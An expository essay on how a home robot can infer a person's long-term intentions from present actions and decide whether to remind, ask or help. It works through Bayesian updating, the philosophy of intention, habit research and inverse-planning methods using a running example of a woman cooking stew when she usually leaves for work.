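# Inferring a person's long-term intentions from short-term actions to decide when a robot should offer help

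## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Proactive assistance is help that a robot gives without being asked. It is appealing because it saves people the work of giving instructions for every chore. But a robot in a kitchen or workshop sees only what a person is doing now, while useful help often depends on what the person wants by the end of the morning or the week. The research problem is to infer these longer-term intentions from current actions and then decide whether to help, nearly always with incomplete evidence.

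Ana usually leaves for work at 8:30. At 8:15 on a Tuesday, she takes beef and onions out of the fridge and starts a stew that needs two hours on the stove. A robot in her kitchen could help her cook, remind her of the time, ask about her plans, or do nothing.

Each of these is right in some situation, but the robot can't tell from the onions which situation Ana is in. If she has lost track of time, a reminder is very useful, and peeling carrots makes things worse because it gets her further into a job she will have to abandon. If she has the day off, she will be glad of the peeled carrots and mildly annoyed by the reminder. If she is working from home today, the stew can simmer while she works, and she may want ten minutes of help followed by quiet. If she has decided to leave at eleven, she has already thought about what the robot would bring up.

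Ana's morning is based on a case in Sun, Wu and colleagues' *Learning Long Short-Term Intention within Human Daily Behaviors* (2025), where a woman is cooking when she would usually be going to work. They compare three robots. One does nothing, and she may forget something important. Another helps with the cooking, and the more important thing goes undone. The robot they favour infers her long-term intention and warns her. Their motivating question is what a robot should do when people make mistakes. That is a fair question, but the robot first has to work out whether the person has made a mistake, since only one of the four explanations for Ana's stew involves one.

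Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, describe a milder ambiguity, in which one person who sets out a mug wants coffee and another wants hot water for tea. They argue that the missing information lies in the person's habits rather than in the scene, so a robot can learn it by watching for a few days. Habits help less with Ana, because the robot already knows her habit, and that habit is what makes the morning puzzling. The information it lacks is closer to the "hidden state" in the user model that Patel and Chernova (2026) present in *Robots That Take Initiative*. This variable covers hunger, fatigue and outside influences such as other people and events. It would include a message that Ana's manager sent last night, which changes what she wants this morning but can't be detected by a camera in the kitchen.

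The robot's work divides into four tasks:

1. Infer the intentions. From the onions, the clock and Ana's past mornings, the robot works out what she is probably doing and what she probably wants later.
2. Keep the uncertain ones open. Going to the office, having the day off and working from home all stay in play until something rules them out.
3. Compare the present action with the longer aim. A two-hour stew fits a day off and clashes with an 8:30 departure.
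4. Choose a response.

The order of the tasks matters because an error in one carries into the next. If a robot leaves out "day off" in the second task, it will find a conflict in the third and confidently give a wrong reminder in the fourth.

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent as a decision. At every time step the system chooses whether to act or stay silent, and either choice can be wrong. Help that comes too early disrupts people, but it can also come too late to be useful, as when someone has already gone out without the thing they needed. For Ana, help is useful for about fifteen minutes.

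### Actions, intentions and goals

An action is a single observed step, such as opening the fridge. A short-term intention is the immediate purpose of the present actions, here cooking a stew. A long-term intention is an aim that extends beyond the present activity, such as getting to work on time. Sun and colleagues arrange the three in layers. They infer the short-term intention from the actions seen so far and the ones their model predicts next, and the long-term intention from a much longer record of routines and past intentions. They also say that long-term intentions reflect a person's values, and they take a large step in inferring those values from patterns of behaviour. Leaving at 8:30 every day is evidence that a person intends to leave at 8:30 today, but a habit is not yet an intention, which philosophers usually take to involve some commitment.

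A goal is a state of the world that a person is trying to bring about, as the robot's model represents it. The robot works from a list of goals that a programmer or a program drew up, and the person's actual intention may not be on it. Somebody also has to decide how broad or specific each goal should be. Patel and Chernova point out that "goal" can mean anything from picking up an apple to making breakfast, and that no earlier method had generated its own list of goals. In their model, people pursue goals because finishing them produces value, and that value depends on circumstances. For example, a prepared meal is worth more to someone who is hungry.

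### Bayes' rule, with Ana's stew as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a belief when evidence comes in. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is taken into account. To get it, multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

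P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

*Bayesianism* (Rescorla, 2024) lists reading other people's behaviour as one application. For example, the hypothesis might be that Drew wants to turn on the light, and the evidence might be that Drew is walking towards the switch.

For Ana, take two hypotheses: she means to leave at 8:30 today, or she does not. The second lumps together the day off, working from home and the later start. Suppose she has left at 8:30 on nine weekdays out of ten, so the prior for leaving is 0.9. Suppose also that when she means to leave she starts a long cooking job at 8:15 only one time in fifty, and that on her other mornings she does so three times in ten. Then:

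- Leaving: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- Not leaving: 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030
- Posterior for leaving: 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.030) = 0.375

One stew has lowered the robot's confidence that she is leaving from 90% to 37.5%. The odds form of the rule, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), gives the same result with less arithmetic. The prior odds that she is leaving are nine to one, and the stew is fifteen times as likely if she is staying, so the new odds that she is leaving are nine to fifteen.

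People often go wrong by forgetting the prior. In Rescorla's worked example, a disease affects 2.5% of the population, and a blood test gives the wrong result for 5% of people who have the disease and 5% of people who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 33% chance of having the disease. A robot with months of data on Ana could make the opposite mistake, trusting her routine so much that it ignores what is in the pot.

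The answer depends heavily on the one-in-fifty figure. If Ana is absent-minded and the true figure is one in ten, the posterior for leaving is 0.75, and the most likely explanation is that she has forgotten the time. The robot can estimate the prior from a few weeks of mornings, but it will have seen Ana lose track of time far less often, perhaps never, so its estimate of the decisive figure will be its least reliable.

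Deciding whether to help requires knowing how good or bad each outcome would be, as well as how probable it is. Decision theory combines the two in an act's expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Suppose a reminder is worth 10 to Ana if she meant to leave and −2 if she did not, and silence is worth 0 either way. The reminder's expected utility is 0.375 × 10 − 0.625 × 2 = 2.5, so the robot should give it even though she probably doesn't need it. If a needless reminder were worth −7 instead of −2, the expected utility would be −0.625 and the robot should stay silent.

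### Questions and reminders

A robot asks Ana a clarifying question when it is unsure what she wants, and reminds her when it suspects that she has overlooked something. At a kitchen counter, "Are you going in today?" and "It's quarter past eight" can have much the same effect, but the first is a clarifying question and the second is a reminder. Patel and Chernova make a similar distinction between clarifications, which correct the robot's belief about what the user values, and explanations, which correct the user's belief about the world. They illustrate explanations with a person who steps into the road without seeing a car, a case where the robot has nothing to ask.

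*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on when people ask for clarification. In the first, 125 participants chose replies in scenes such as a bar, where a customer asks what drinks there are. With eight drinks available, participants asked a question back more often when they had no idea of the customer's taste than when they were nearly certain of it. With four drinks there was no credible difference, since a bartender can list them all. In the second experiment, 120 participants rated how likely they would be to ask about instructions such as a friend's request for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, and further uncertainty added nothing. When a mistake would do more harm, such as breaking down the wrong door with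 a sledgehammer, the rating rose by about 4 points.

They model the choice with expected regret, the amount someone can expect to lose by acting now rather than with full information. In Ana's case, the robot's best act so far is the reminder, but with full information it would have kept quiet on the mornings when she is not leaving. The expected regret is 0.625 × 2 = 1.25, so a question is worth asking if it burdens her by less than that and she answers truthfully and in time. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use a related trade-off in a cooking robot. It asks whether the person wants red or white sauce only when its uncertainty about the dish outweighs the burden of interrupting, which they set highest just after the previous question.

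*ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test for reminders, based on prospective memory, the human ability to remember to act on an intention when the right moment comes. Under this test, help is due only if the person formed the intention, has not yet resolved it, and can act on it now. These conditions separate Ana's four situations quite neatly. On a day off, she never formed the intention to go in. If she formed it and then rang the office to say she would be late, she has resolved it. If she has lost track of time, all three conditions hold at 8:15, but by 8:50 the third fails because a reminder can no longer get her there on time.

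Questions and needless reminders also burden Ana differently. Both take her attention, but a question obliges her to answer, while a needless reminder implies that she forgot. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemoProAgent*, treat every reminder as an interruption and conclude that silence is almost always correct. To pass their test for assistants that watch video from a wearer's point of view, an assistant must therefore speak exactly once, within the right window and with the right content. GPT-5.3-Chat passed 96% of the time when they gave it the relevant memory at the right moment, 38% when it had to pick the moment itself, and 15% when it had to retrieve the memory from a year of the user's history.

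Timing has also been a problem for families who have lived with a robot that gives reminders. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planned reminders with ten families, then left a mobile robot with eight of them for four days. Even for a fixed ten o'clock bedtime, the families asked for a small window of time so that the robot wouldn't miss the right moment or speak at an irrelevant one. Parents liked handing over some of the nagging, but interviews also revealed tensions over timing and the robot's authority in the household.

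Some designs mix clarifying questions with reminders. When the short-term intention matches none of the five long-term intentions on its list, the robot that Sun and colleagues propose "raises a query to remind the user if anything has been missed". This message is triggered like a reminder but worded as a question. That may well be polite, but it makes the robot hard to score. If Ana replies that she has the day off, the message has succeeded as a clarifying question but failed as a reminder, so the designer needs to know which it was supposed to be.

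### Three levels of proactivity

How much a robot has to infer depends on what people have told it. Patel and Chernova sort assistance into three levels by what the robot knows at the start about the person's goal and behaviour, meaning how the person goes about reaching that goal.

| Level | What the robot knows | In Ana's kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| L0, reactive | The goal and the behaviour | Ana and the robot follow a recipe in a fixed order |
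| L1, collaborative | The goal only | Ana asks for help with the stew, and the robot works out how she likes to make it |
| L2, unprompted | Neither | Ana says nothing |

They think L0 is realistic only in rigid settings such as manufacturing, where someone has fixed the order of the work in advance, or where no person is present. L1 needs exact knowledge of the goal, which is also rare outside repetitive industrial jobs such as assembly. At L2 the robot has only the present state of the home and its history. Only this level spares people the effort of delegating, but in their simulations some earlier methods made more work than they saved at this level.

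The levels are harder to apply when a person has aims on more than one timescale. If Ana says "help me with this stew", the robot is at L1 for the stew but still at L2 for the rest of her day, so it can chop exactly as she likes and still contribute to her missing work.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses a different scale, depth, which measures how far an assistant goes. The assistant can prepare something quietly, suggest it, or carry it out without asking for confirmation. A robot at L2 could do any of these. In the paper's study of 30 people, trust dropped sharply after a single intervention at the wrong depth, even when the result was correct, and returning to the preferred depth did not always restore it. The study concerned software agents, whose work a user can often discard. A robot that starts on Ana's carrots can't undo its work as easily, so it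 has a reason to stay near the cautious end of the scale while it is still guessing at her plans for the morning.

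## What a long-term intention is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three things the word "intention" can refer to: intending to do something in the future, doing one thing with the intention of doing another, and doing something intentionally. For example, Ana can intend to be at her desk by nine, chop onions with the intention of making a stew, and chop them intentionally rather than by accident. A robot that infers "making a stew" has identified the intention with which she is chopping. Her intention to be at her desk by nine is harder to detect because she can have it before she acts on it.

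### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that an intention for the future is a commitment, and so differs in kind from even a strong desire. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows there is time for only one. She can want both without being irrational, but it would be irrational to intend both, because a person's intentions should fit together into a plan she could carry out.

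*Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) illustrates the effects of this commitment with the example of a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once Bratman intends to take the flight, he has settled whether to go but still has to decide how to reach the airport. He also intends to meet a friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limo and leaves a cab or a bus. If he settles on a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one. Until then he will normally not reconsider, and Bratman counts this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. People need it because deliberation takes time, and because they and others plan around decisions already made.

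A long-term intention here is a person's decision about what to do later. The person does not normally reconsider it without a reason and relies on it when planning other things.

Ana can still revise her intention. In another of Bratman's examples, someone who has decided on the theatre rather than a concert finds that the theatre tickets cost more than expected. They might choose the concert if they reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time and effort, so it can be reasonable to go to the theatre without doing so. People therefore sensibly carry out some plans that they would drop if they reconsidered. They also drop plans overnight for good reasons, so even a robot that heard Ana decide on Monday to go in on Tuesday can't be sure at 8:15 that the decision still stands.

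Bratman's demand for consistency also has a limit, so a robot that sees someone pursuing two incompatible aims can't assume the person has made a mistake. He imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, where the machines make it impossible to hit both targets. Trying for both is still a sensible way to raise the chance of hitting one. Bratman argues that the player tries for each target without intending to hit either. A rival view in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry allows the player to intend both, and treats consistency as a demand that good reasons can outweigh. Similarly, Ana might start the stew while waiting to hear whether she can work from home, ready to turn off the stove if the answer is no.

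### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, builds on Bratman and divides intentions into three levels according to what they do:

- A distal intention ends deliberation about which aim to pursue and prompts planning about the means. The person then has to keep it in prospective memory until the time comes.
- A proximal intention starts the action now, fits the plan to the situation at hand, and guides the action until it is over.
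- A motor intention sets the details of the movement. For example, people grip a cup differently depending on whether they mean to drink from it or turn it upside down.

The short-term intention that a household robot infers is roughly a proximal intention, and the long-term intention is roughly a distal one. The "actions" the robot recognizes, such as opening the fridge, are much coarser than anything at the motor level.

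Ana's intention to go to work counts as long-term because it extends beyond the cooking and limits how much of it she can do. Work is only fifteen minutes away, while the cooking, her short-term intention, will take two hours to complete. "Long-term" therefore does not simply mean "further off in time". Neither does "distal", which Pacherie chose partly to avoid that impression.

For Pacherie, distal intentions also guide the action while it is happening. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) explain in *Intentions* that Bratman's future-directed intention is replaced by a present-directed one when the time to act arrives, whereas a distal intention continues to exercise what they call rational control. It keeps the action and its side effects consistent with the person's reasons for doing it and with her wider commitments. Missing work is a side effect of making a stew at 8:15, so if Ana's intention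 to go in were still working properly, it should have stopped her from starting. Either she has forgotten the intention, she has revised it, or she is knowingly acting against it.

Not every action involves all three levels. Pacherie notes that people make some decisions on the spot, with no separate distal intention, and that routine actions can begin without even a proximal one. For example, Ana may pick up her keys every morning without deciding to.

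### Habits, preferences, plans and values

*Towards parsimony in habit measurement* (2012) defines habits as patterns of behaviour that a familiar context triggers automatically after enough repetition there. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* (2023) gives priority to regularity, or how reliably someone does something when the opportunity arises. By that standard, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as switching off the light whenever one leaves a room. Neither definition requires the person to have decided anything. A robot can estimate regularity from its records, but it can't see whether an action was automatic.

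A preference ranks options without settling on one. Ana may prefer working from home and still intend to go to the office.

Intentions are parts of larger plans. Bratman (1987) describes people's plans as partial, so Ana's plan may include arriving by nine but leave open whether she takes the bus. Engineers, however, usually use "plan" to mean a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A computer can produce such a plan even if no person has it in mind.

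A value, such as health or reliability, is more general still. It influences many decisions without determining any of them, so two people who care equally about being reliable may leave for work an hour apart. A person can also judge an action to be best without intending to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives the example of a smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to keep smoking.

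### From values to labels

Sun and colleagues call long-term intentions "value-based" because they assume that a person's values show in patterns of behaviour. They think a robot typically has to watch one person for more than two weeks to learn those patterns.

The paper's measure of long-term intentions is more modest. Participants acted out their daily routines in a virtual apartment and labelled each action with its purpose, which the paper identifies as the short-term intention. The long-term model takes these labels as an additional input, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true label than to any other intention recorded for that person. The paper doesn't describe labelling long-term intentions separately or measuring anyone's values. In practice, the predicted "long-term intention" appears to be what the person usually intends at that time.

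For Ana at 8:15 on a Tuesday, that would be getting ready for work. This is a sensible guess, because habits and intentions tend to agree. In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. Habit had triggered 65% of the behaviours, and 76% were in line with the person's intentions. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% were both triggered by habit and in line with intentions.

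In those figures, 46 of the 65 behaviours that habit triggered (about 71%) matched an intention, compared with 30 of the other 35 (about 86%). Habitual behaviour was thus a weaker guide to what people intended, even though it should be the easiest behaviour for a robot that learns routines to predict. The 71% may also be an overestimate, since the prompt described in Rebar (2025), *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, asked how much people had wanted to do the behaviour, and people can want to do something without being committed to it.

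### Three cases where the pattern fails

Suppose Ana eats cake at nine every evening and has decided to stop. A model trained on her evenings will predict that she eats cake, so it will detect no conflict when she takes out a plate. Sun and colleagues mention resisting high-calorie food while on a diet as an example of a long-term benefit a robot should understand, but the record of a dieter who usually gives in will mostly show them eating that food.

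Evidence on snacking makes it hard to accept that Ana's behaviour shows what she really values, whatever she tells people. *Do habits always override intentions?* (2015) found that habitual snackers ate more snacks over two weeks and that people who intended to avoid snacking ate fewer. The effect of intention did not depend on habit strength, although researchers had generally expected strong habits to weaken it. The results also suggested that at least some participants had both the habit and the intention to resist it. The study counted total snacks, so it can't show whether someone followed the habit or the intention on a given evening, but the intentions were evidently real.

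The reply also undermines the robot's purpose. If regular behaviour defines a person's values, no regular behaviour can go against them. The robot will flag Ana's first salad as a possible mistake, but never her usual cake. It will be detecting unusual behaviour, which only partly overlaps with mistaken behaviour.

"I want to stop" can express a wish, a judgement about what would be best, or a decision. Only the decision is a long-term intention in Bratman's sense, but the robot can't distinguish it from the other two by the empty plate alone, which looks the same in all three cases.

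Suppose Ana changed jobs last week and now leaves at 9:30 instead of 8:30. Her intention changed as soon as she accepted the new hours, but the robot's record still consists mostly of departures for her old job. If it has seen sixty departures at 8:30 and five at 9:30, a simple count gives 8:30 a probability of 60/65, or 92%, so the robot will keep reminding her to leave at the old time.

Giving more weight to recent days helps. If each new morning counts for 30% of the estimate and everything earlier for 70%, the old routine counts for only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, after five mornings. But a week's holiday would have the same effect, and the robot would then not expect her to return to work. *TRACE* (2026), a system that recognises activities from smart-home sensors, can tolerate an isolated departure from routine but can't tell whether repeated departures reflect a lasting change, a temporary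 one or errors in its own recognition. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) studies temporary changes with a robot that searches for objects in the home of someone who falls ill. Without being told about the illness, the robot has to adapt, notice when the healthy routine returns, and remember the sick week for next time. Keeping its past sightings available helped its searches.

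A robot can recover quickly from a change in routine if it sees what the person does instead. Lee and colleagues switched a simulated user from a routine with cereal to one with vitamins. On the first day, their system's memory of the old routine made it worse at predicting useful tasks than a vision-language model with no memory of the user. The system recovered after one memory update, but someone starting a new job would most welcome help with the time on the first day, before that update.

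Ana's appointment on Tuesday at ten is her first with this dentist, so her record contains no pattern that would predict it. Sun and colleagues' paper opens with a similar example, in which someone absorbed in complicated cooking forgets an appointment with a friend, and an intelligent robot should suggest stopping to go and meet the friend. If the two meet every Tuesday, the robot could learn that from the record. If they arranged the meeting by phone last night, the model will predict whatever the person usually does at that hour. If that is cooking, the robot will find no conflict and will help with the cooking, which Sun and colleagues say would make it seem unintelligent.

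### What else a robot can learn from

All three cases become easier if the robot has other sources of information. It could find the dentist appointment in a calendar, learn about the decision on cake from a stated goal, and establish the new working hours by asking one question. Asking works well for plans that have no history. In *Why do we forget?* (Haas, Hering and colleagues, 2026), 102 distance-learning students entered two non-routine intentions for the next day on their phones each evening, over two periods of five days. The typing took about a minute a day and produced 1,823 intentions, including dentist appointments.

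Stated intentions go out of date too. The students did not carry out 565 of theirs, or about 31%. They forgot only 54 of these, just under 10%. They had rescheduled or changed priorities in 190 cases, run out of time in 97, and lacked energy or motivation in 86. In a second dataset of 409 plans, forgetting accounted for about 14% of the missed ones. People may not always report their reasons accurately, and the diary excluded routines, so these proportions may not hold for someone who misses her usual departure. Still, a robot that treats every missed calendar entry as forgotten would be wrong most of the time.

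Mylopoulos and Pacherie distinguish goal intentions, which specify only what someone will do, from implementation intentions, which also specify when, where and how. A robot can use "When I've finished dinner, I'll make tea instead" more easily than "I'm going to eat less cake", because it can recognise when dinner is over. These if-then plans also make people more likely to achieve their goals, but the cue can occur on an evening when the plan no longer makes sense, such as a birthday.

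Patterns are still useful evidence. Because Ana leaves nine times in ten, the robot has good reason to start the morning expecting her to leave, and on most mornings nobody will have given it better information. But it should not treat the pattern as the intention itself, because it would then have no way to find out when the two differ.

From here on, "long-term intention" means a commitment in Bratman's sense whose aim extends beyond the present activity. A model's prediction from past behaviour is an estimate of that commitment. The rate at which such a model predicts a person's usual label measures how well it has learned her routine. That rate reflects her commitments only to the extent that she acts on them.

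## Inferring a goal by assuming the person is planning

With inverse planning, the robot combines the record of Ana's routine with an estimate of which goal would make her present actions a sensible plan. Walking to the fridge makes sense if she wants to cook and much less sense if she wants to pack a bag. The robot can make this estimate without having seen her cook or pack, as long as it has the locations of the fridge and the bag.

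The method relies on people choosing fairly efficient ways to reach their goals. This assumption often holds in a kitchen, but it may fail for Ana's stew.

### From extra steps to a probability

The calculation goes like this:

1. List the goals the person might have and give each one a prior.
2. For each goal, find the cheapest plan. A planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, does this. The cost can be in steps, minutes or effort.
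3. For each goal, find the cheapest plan that includes what the person has done so far, and subtract the cost found in step 2. The difference is the extra cost of the person's actions under that goal.
4. Turn each extra cost into a likelihood, so that costlier actions are less likely.
5. Apply Bayes' rule.

Step 4 usually relies on the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With extra cost as the score, the whole calculation comes down to:

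P(goal given actions) is proportional to P(goal) × exp(−β × extra cost)

The number β (beta) sets how efficient the robot expects people to be. At β = 1, each extra step makes an action about 2.7 times less likely.

Suppose the robot is considering two goals for Ana, "cook" with a prior of 0.3 and "pack a bag" with a prior of 0.7. She walks to the fridge. This adds no steps to cooking and three steps to packing, because her bag is in the hall. With β = 1:

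- Cook: 0.3 × exp(0) = 0.300
- Pack a bag: 0.7 × exp(−3) = 0.7 × 0.050 = 0.035
- Posterior for cooking: 0.300 / 0.335 = 0.90

If she then takes out her lunchbox, which adds four steps to cooking and none to packing, the robot repeats the calculation with 0.90 as the prior for cooking. The posterior for cooking drops to 0.14.

The answer after the walk to the fridge depends a great deal on β:

| β | Likelihood under "pack a bag" relative to "cook" | Posterior for "cook" |
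|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0.99 |

At β = 0, the robot assumes people move at random, so it can't infer a goal from the walk. At β = 2, it treats a three-step detour on the way to a goal as near proof that the person isn't heading there. A designer has to estimate β from how people behave, and the estimate holds only for the unit used to measure detours, since counting in half-steps would double the length of each one.

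### Where the formula comes from

Older programs for recognising plans mostly needed a hand-made library of the plans people might follow. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner that works out the plans itself. Their first rule kept a goal only if at least one of its optimal plans included the observed actions. This is the same as making β infinite, so the rule would eliminate "pack a bag" as soon as Ana turned towards the fridge. It also doesn't rank the goals that remain.

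Their next paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), gives an example where the strict rule fails. A walker crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six possible goals. Because the walker doesn't take a shortest path, the strict rule eliminates all six, including the one the walker eventually reaches. The new method ranks the goals instead. Three goals lead at first, two lead after the seventh step, and only the true goal leads after the eleventh.

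The 2010 method also measures extra cost differently, as the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions minus the cost of the cheapest plan that does not include them. If Δ is that difference, the likelihood is 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)). A goal that requires what the person did therefore gets a higher likelihood than one that merely allows it. If Ana can't cook without going to the fridge, the likelihood under "cook" is 1, the likelihood under "pack a bag" is 0.047, and the posterior for cooking is 0.90 as before. If she could cook at the same cost from the cupboard, the likelihood under "cook" falls to 0.5 and the posterior to 0.82. The simpler formula gives a posterior of 0.90 in both cases.

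Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six simulated settings. In one, a program had to work out whether someone in a kitchen was making breakfast, lunch or dinner from the objects they took and the appliances they used. Given 10% of the actions, the program had the true meal among its top-ranked goals in 88% of cases, and given half or more, it did in all cases. A planner that always finds an optimal plan took between 78 and 488 seconds per problem, while one that stops at the first plan it finds was as accurate in under two seconds. However, in a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks to spell one of twenty words, the fast planner ranked the true word top at most 73% of the time, while the slow one always did. The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the person and the observer know the full starting situation, so it can't account for someone who doesn't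 know that the fridge is empty.

### Do people reason this way?

*Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed much the same calculation as a theory of how people understand each other. It applies the softmax to each action in turn rather than to whole plans. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animated dots move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

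Participants' ratings depended on both what the dot did and what it could have done. When the dot moved around a solid wall, participants rated two of the goals about equally, because the path was the shortest to both. When the wall had a gap and the dot still moved around the wall, they rated one of these goals as less likely, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. A robot that predicts the next action only from past sequences, without considering the alternatives, would have trouble making this inference.

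The paper opens with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. She might be behaving erratically, she might have changed her mind, or she might have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation. The first keeps the goal fixed and attributes odd behaviour to a low β. The second gives the goal a set probability of changing after any action. The third allows a subgoal on the way to the final goal. Ana's stew could fit any of them, since she may have lost track of time, decided this morning to stay at home, or wanted the stew finished before she leaves at eleven. The model with changing goals matched people's ratings best in the first experiment, but that experiment used dots without deadlines, so it did not test whether someone had forgotten one.

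### When there are too many goals to check

The 2010 method runs the planner twice for every goal, so twenty goals need forty plans. That becomes impractical when goals are combinations, such as three plates, three forks and three glasses on one of two tables.

Particle methods replace the full list with a sample of weighted guesses, called particles, about the person's goal and usually their plan. For Ana, a robot might start with 100 particles of weight 1, 30 for cooking and 70 for packing. When she walks to the fridge, the robot multiplies the weight of each packing particle by 0.05. The cooking particles now have a total weight of 30 and the packing particles 3.5, so the probability of cooking is again 0.90. The robot can then resample by drawing 100 new particles in proportion to these weights, which focuses its computation on the likelier guesses.

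Resampling can eliminate a goal that has few particles, and later evidence won't bring it back. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) deal with this by occasionally proposing goals close to the current situation, including ones the program has dropped. They also save time by extending each particle's plan only when the person's actions reach its end. In a maze with locked doors and three gems as possible goals, their system took about 3 seconds to start. A standard method that first works out the best action for every situation and goal took 3,326 seconds and still learned nothing useful.

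A neural network can suggest which guesses to try. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated household with 661 distinct goals across five chores, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge. The network proposes 20 goals based on how the home has changed since the start, and a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps for each one. The system discards a goal if the person does something that isn't in its predicted plan. When no goals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more. In one example, the person walks towards the dishwasher and the system drops the goals that involve apples and salmon. After the person picks up a fork, the system assigns a high probability to setting a table, but it can't identify which table until the person walks towards one.

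Replacing the network's proposals with random ones made goal inference much worse, and without the planning check the system took much longer to become accurate. Discarding particles outright is a crude form of Bayes' rule, so one absent-minded step by the person can eliminate the true goal until the network proposes it again. The network can also only propose combinations of 136 kinds of fact, such as a fork being on a table, so it can't propose a goal like catching the 8:40 bus.

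*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops the fixed list of goals. In its version of the lettered blocks, the goal can be any word. When the system sees "i" on top of "n", it proposes "pink", and a planning model then scores that proposal against what the person does next.

### Adding what the person says

Language can help because people often mention part of their plan. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a person plans for both themselves and the assistant, then mentions a few of the steps aloud. A language model estimates how likely someone with a given plan would be to say those words, and the system multiplies this by the likelihood of the person's actions under that plan. For example, if someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives",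 the assistant can infer from the plates that they want three of each.

The table shows the average probability that each version gave to the true goal:

| Evidence | Doors, keys and gems (30 problems) | Simulated household (25 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The problems deliberately included ambiguous instructions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Still, inferring the goal from actions alone was little better than chance in the first setting, which had four possible goals.

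The system models a joint plan in which the robot has a part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it would be easy to mistakenly treat the robot's own behaviour as evidence about that plan. With Ana, the robot could then infer from having stood still that she must want something it can't help with. Its inaction is not evidence about her goal, so they update only on what the human does and says.

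Their system checked every possible goal, which was feasible because no problem had more than twelve. For larger problems, they suggest particle methods, with language models proposing the hypotheses. Ghose and colleagues' 2025 cooking robot, which asks about red or white sauce, also combines actions and language, but it aims to infer goals that nobody has listed in advance.

In *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead trained a small language model to infer intentions directly. For example, when someone puts several books in a box and then asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?", the model first predicts what the person wants, then chooses the robot's actions. It succeeded on 64.5% of test tasks, more than a version of GPT-4 with prompts written for the job. That comparison is weak evidence about today's much stronger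 language models. The more lasting finding is that both kinds of model did better when they inferred the intention as a separate step.

A language model is well suited to suggesting explanations for what Ana is doing, such as a day off, a lunch guest or a cancelled meeting. To assign each explanation a probability, the robot still has to check how well that explanation predicts her actions, as the planning check does in the household system of Puig and colleagues.

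### Reading a mistake as a different goal

Suppose a robot assumes that Ana never makes mistakes. She can't both cook a two-hour stew on the stove and leave at 8:30, so the likelihood that she would start the stew if she intended to leave for work is zero. The posterior probability that she intends to leave is then also zero, however reliable her routine has been. The robot concludes that she is staying at home and starts peeling carrots to help her cook.

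Lowering β makes this less extreme, but it treats the mistake as random noise. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the same softmax and notes that the softmax can account only for non-systematic departures from the best plan. Ana's behaviour is systematic. She chooses the right ingredients and prepares them in the right order, as part of a good plan for a morning when she doesn't have to be anywhere.

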